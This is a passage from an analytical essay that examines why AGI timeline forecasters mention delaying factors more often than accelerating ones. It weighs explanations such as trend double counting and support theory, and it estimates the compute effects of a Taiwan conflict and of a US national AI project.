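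Delaying mentions outnumber accelerating ones in every column, but the columns aren't independent. The same teams produced both XPT columns, Sanders competed in the XPT, and Lifland belonged to Samotsvety before he worked on the AI Futures forecasts. If either kind of mention were equally likely to lead in a column, delaying mentions would lead in all of them by chance one time in 64 with independent columns, or one time in 16 with only four independent groups. The direction of the imbalance is therefore fairly secure, but its size is uncertain.

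### Whether the trend already includes the boosts

Many forecasters begin with a trend in computing, spending or test scores. Those trends took shape while the United States and China were already competing over AI and companies were investing heavily. A forecaster who extends the trend and then assumes competition will speed up progress further could be counting its effect twice.

The AI Futures Project is the best example supporting this explanation. Rivalry with China is central to its most famous scenario, but its models extrapolate trends in task length, coding uplift and revenue, with no separate adjustment for a race. A forecaster using such a model has little reason to mention racing when explaining their date.

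However, past trends also include past delays. The data that forecasters extended already covered a pandemic and several recessions. XPT team 336, in a passage that Hadshar quotes, says that the pandemic had raised the cost of hardware and electricity, and expects costs to come down again. If being reflected in past data were a good enough reason to leave out racing, it would also be a reason to leave out the next recession, but forecasters in three of the six columns mentioned a downturn.

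The explanation also doesn't work for national mobilization or crisis-driven investment. No government ran an AI programme on a wartime scale during the years these forecasters took their trends from, so the extended trends don't include the effect of one. At most, the explanation accounts for the low count for racing.

### Whether questions about dates invite reasons for delay

Forecasters may think of a timeline as a schedule, which makes possible delays the obvious thing to write about. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built this focus on delays into their method by listing what has to go right for AGI to arrive by 2043.

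The XPT comes close to an experiment on this point, because the same teams answered questions about dates and about money. On dates, they mentioned delaying factors six times and accelerating factors once. A question about the price of chips doesn't set a milestone that anyone could miss, but delaying factors still led by eight mentions to two on costs and spending. These counts are too small to show a difference between the two ratios.

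The wording may still affect which boosts come to mind, since team 337 brought up a national project only on the question about money.

The responses to LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress somewhat support the idea. Panelists had as much room to explain a fast outcome as a slow one, and the published reasons contain one accelerating factor and no delaying ones. But that count depends on the phrase about national security.

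Asking about delaying and accelerating factors together would be a much better test. The Forecasting Research Institute put such a question to LEAP panelists in 2026, but its post doesn't report the answers. If panelists chose state programmes about as often as wars or laws, other groups probably left state programmes out because nobody had asked about them. If they chose mostly wars, laws and recessions, that would suggest that forecasters expect outside events to slow AI. If they chose mostly technical factors, such as better algorithms or a shortage of data, the answers would reveal little about how forecasters expect outside events to affect AI.

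### Why a longer list can seem more likely

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) argued in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. People tend to overlook many of the possibilities that a broad description covers. Naming those possibilities separately brings them to mind, so their combined support is usually greater than the support for the broad description.

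In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58%. The averages for its parts were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, which add up to 73%. Splitting the same deaths into three categories raised the total estimate by 15 percentage points.

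This could matter most for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who listed five delays separately and ended up with a 62% chance that at least one of them derails AGI. Suppose that listing them inflated each risk by the same ratio as in the experiment, 73 ÷ 58, or about 1.26. Dividing the five risks by 1.26 changes the chance of avoiding all of them from 38% to

0.76 × 0.92 × 0.76 × 0.92 × 0.96 ≈ 47%

Their forecast would rise from 0.4% to 0.5%. If the technical estimate were 50% and the delays were the same, the correction would add more than four percentage points.

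Support theory applies to accelerating factors as well as delaying ones. A forecaster who separately considered an American programme, a Chinese programme, an international project and a wartime investment boom would probably find acceleration more likely than one who considered "government help" as a whole. The theory can therefore explain why listing delays may push a forecaster's date later than their evidence justifies, but not why people list more delays in the first place.

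Groups that mention delaying factors don't always forecast later dates. XPT team 344 described a disaster that could set humanity back by decades in its rationale for forecasts that gave AGI a 100% chance by 2050. The AI Futures Project, which publishes some of the earliest dates of any group, listed several disasters and slowdowns in order to exclude them.

### What the summaries leave out

Readers of the XPT and LEAP see a small fraction of what participants wrote, and some accelerating reasons are easy to miss even in that fraction. For example, Hadshar places team 337's passage on spending under a heading about a national or international mega-project, but the race between the United States and China appears only in the attached quotation.

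Team 339 made a similar point that is even harder to find, because it is in a footnote to an argument for lower spending rather than among the reasons for higher spending. The team expected AI models to account for a large share of the world economy in 2050, so that big expenditures would make sense "either at the state level or corporation". This doesn't count as national mobilization, because the team seems to mean a state paying for something valuable rather than a wartime effort.

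The organisers' headings also distort the delaying factors. The organisers turned the remark about the end of "easy money" into a heading about companies cutting costs, which hides the wider economic reason. In Hadshar's list for AGI dates, the heading on economic downturns has no quotation about a downturn beneath it, so it may name a delaying factor that no forecaster gave.

LEAP's analysis focuses on why experts disagree, so it could miss outside events. Murphy and colleagues report that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from uncertainty within each expert's own answer. An expert could give a wider range of dates because of a possible war or state programme, but never mention either as a reason for being above or below the rest of the panel.

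Many reasons probably never appear in a summary, because tournament forecasters have little time for each question and may write down only the one or two considerations that influenced them most.

Some reasons are probably missing for these reasons, but that doesn't explain why delaying factors outnumber accelerating ones. Samotsvety, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the AI Futures Project and FutureSearch all published their own explanations, so no outside organiser chose what to keep. Their columns contain 12 delaying mentions and no accelerating ones, compared with 19 delaying and five accelerating in the three columns that rely on summaries. If organisers had been cutting accelerating factors, the first-hand texts should contain more of them.

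(Samotsvety's page does condense a whole meeting, so its members may have discussed boosts that they didn't include.)

### Whether delays are really larger or likelier

Forecasters might also be right to concentrate on delays. The most useful comparison is between losing Taiwan's chips and starting a US national AI project, because both would change how much computing power developers have.

Taiwan makes about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, according to the usual estimate. Suppose that a conflict stops this production for three years while factories elsewhere continue to make the remaining tenth. Suppose also that the world's stock of AI chips would otherwise have doubled every year, and that existing chips keep working. The stock then grows by about a tenth of its original size each year. After three years it is 1.3 times as large as before, when it should have been eight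 times as large. Normal growth would have reached 1.3 in less than five months, so the time lost is

3 − log₂(1.3) ≈ 2.6 years

This assumes that growth resumes at its old pace right after the three years end. The length of the interruption affects the result most. A one-year blockade would cause a delay of about ten months, but XPT team 339 feared that the United States might need decades to bring chip manufacturing home. New factories outside Taiwan would shorten the delay.

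In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much computing a US national project could buy, based on what the government had spent on earlier efforts. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US economic output and the Apollo programme about 0.8%. The same shares of output today would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Epoch converted these amounts into computing using the price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar. It didn't predict that such a project would happen, and it left open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on private companies.

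*What a Real ‘AI Manhattan Project’ Could Look Like* (2025), a blog post about Epoch's work, gives the result as 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, by late 2027. A rough calculation shows what that would take. One year of spending at Apollo's level buys

$244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5.4 × 10²¹ operations per second

If the project ran these chips at half their top speed for six months, it would perform about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, so one year's budget would pay for a training run about 2,000 times as large. To reach 10,000 times GPT-4's total, the project would need several years of spending, cheaper chips or a longer run. It would also need enough factories and power stations to make and power the chips it could afford.

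Epoch AI also estimated that the private data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The national project would reach 2 × 10²⁹, near the top of that range, in 2027. On these figures, it could have made training runs of that size possible as much as three years earlier.

The possible gain is probably smaller now. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at more than $350 billion a year, so private buyers already spend more than an Apollo-sized budget on one supplier's products. A new project would still add money, but its main advantage might be pooling chips that rival companies own separately. Epoch assumed that a company could gather only 10% to 40% of the existing supply for a single training run, so a government that somehow took all of it could use 2.5 to ten times as much. If the computing used in the largest runs would otherwise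 grow fourfold each year, that is a gain of eight to 20 months.

| | Taiwan conflict | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Change in supply | Nine-tenths of new advanced chips disappear for three years | $244 billion a year, or control of all existing AI chips |
| Main assumptions | The stock of chips otherwise doubles yearly, and growth resumes after three years | The government can get the chips and power, and puts them into one training run |
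| Effect on computing | About 2.6 years later | Eight months to three years earlier |

Either event would shift AGI's arrival by less than this if algorithms or data limited progress more than computing did. The ranges overlap enough that the size of the effects alone doesn't justify discussing only one event.

The forecasts also don't clearly show whether a Taiwan conflict or a government-led project is more likely. Samotsvety's footnote implies roughly a 23% chance of a Taiwan conflict before 2030. The professional forecasters in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's workshop gave a government-led project a 28% chance, but they were forecasting who would control the work, not whether it would go faster.

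A war can delay AGI by decades, but a programme to speed it up can save at most the time left before the forecast date. Kokotajlo's August estimate left about 21 months until an automated coder, and a government would use up part of that time setting up a project. A forecaster with dates this early has good reason to think mainly about delays.

Real differences in size may explain the AI Futures column, but not the XPT's. The XPT superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, which left governments nearly four decades to start a crash programme. Yet the only mention of an accelerating event in the tournament's published reasons on dates is team 339's aside on an arms race.

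### Reasons on both sides and accuracy

Research on geopolitical tournaments gives some reason to prefer forecasters who consider both delaying and accelerating factors. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used text analysis to compare the rationales of forecasters of very different skill. The best forecasters scored higher on dialectical complexity, which is how far a writer recognises conflicting considerations and combines them into a conclusion. They also made more use of comparison classes, which are sets of similar past cases. Training and teamwork, which improve accuracy, changed people's rationales in the same ways.

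Forecasters who name reasons on both sides therefore tend to be more accurate, but that doesn't mean adding a sentence about the other side would improve a forecast. Skilled forecasters may write this way because they have already thought the question through. The evidence also comes from questions that resolved quickly. The XPT's superforecasters had excellent records on such questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute found them no more accurate overall than the experts on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

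Samotsvety showed some of the same habit. The only outside events on its page would delay or prevent AGI, although Yagudin and colleagues write that members had discussed how much to worry that selection effects might expose them to more arguments from one side.

Team 339 went further and recognised that war could slow AI or speed it up, but it didn't combine the two effects into a forecast. That would have required estimating how likely war is and how often a war would lead to a crash programme. If only half of all wars led to one, the crash programmes could still cancel most of the expected delay.
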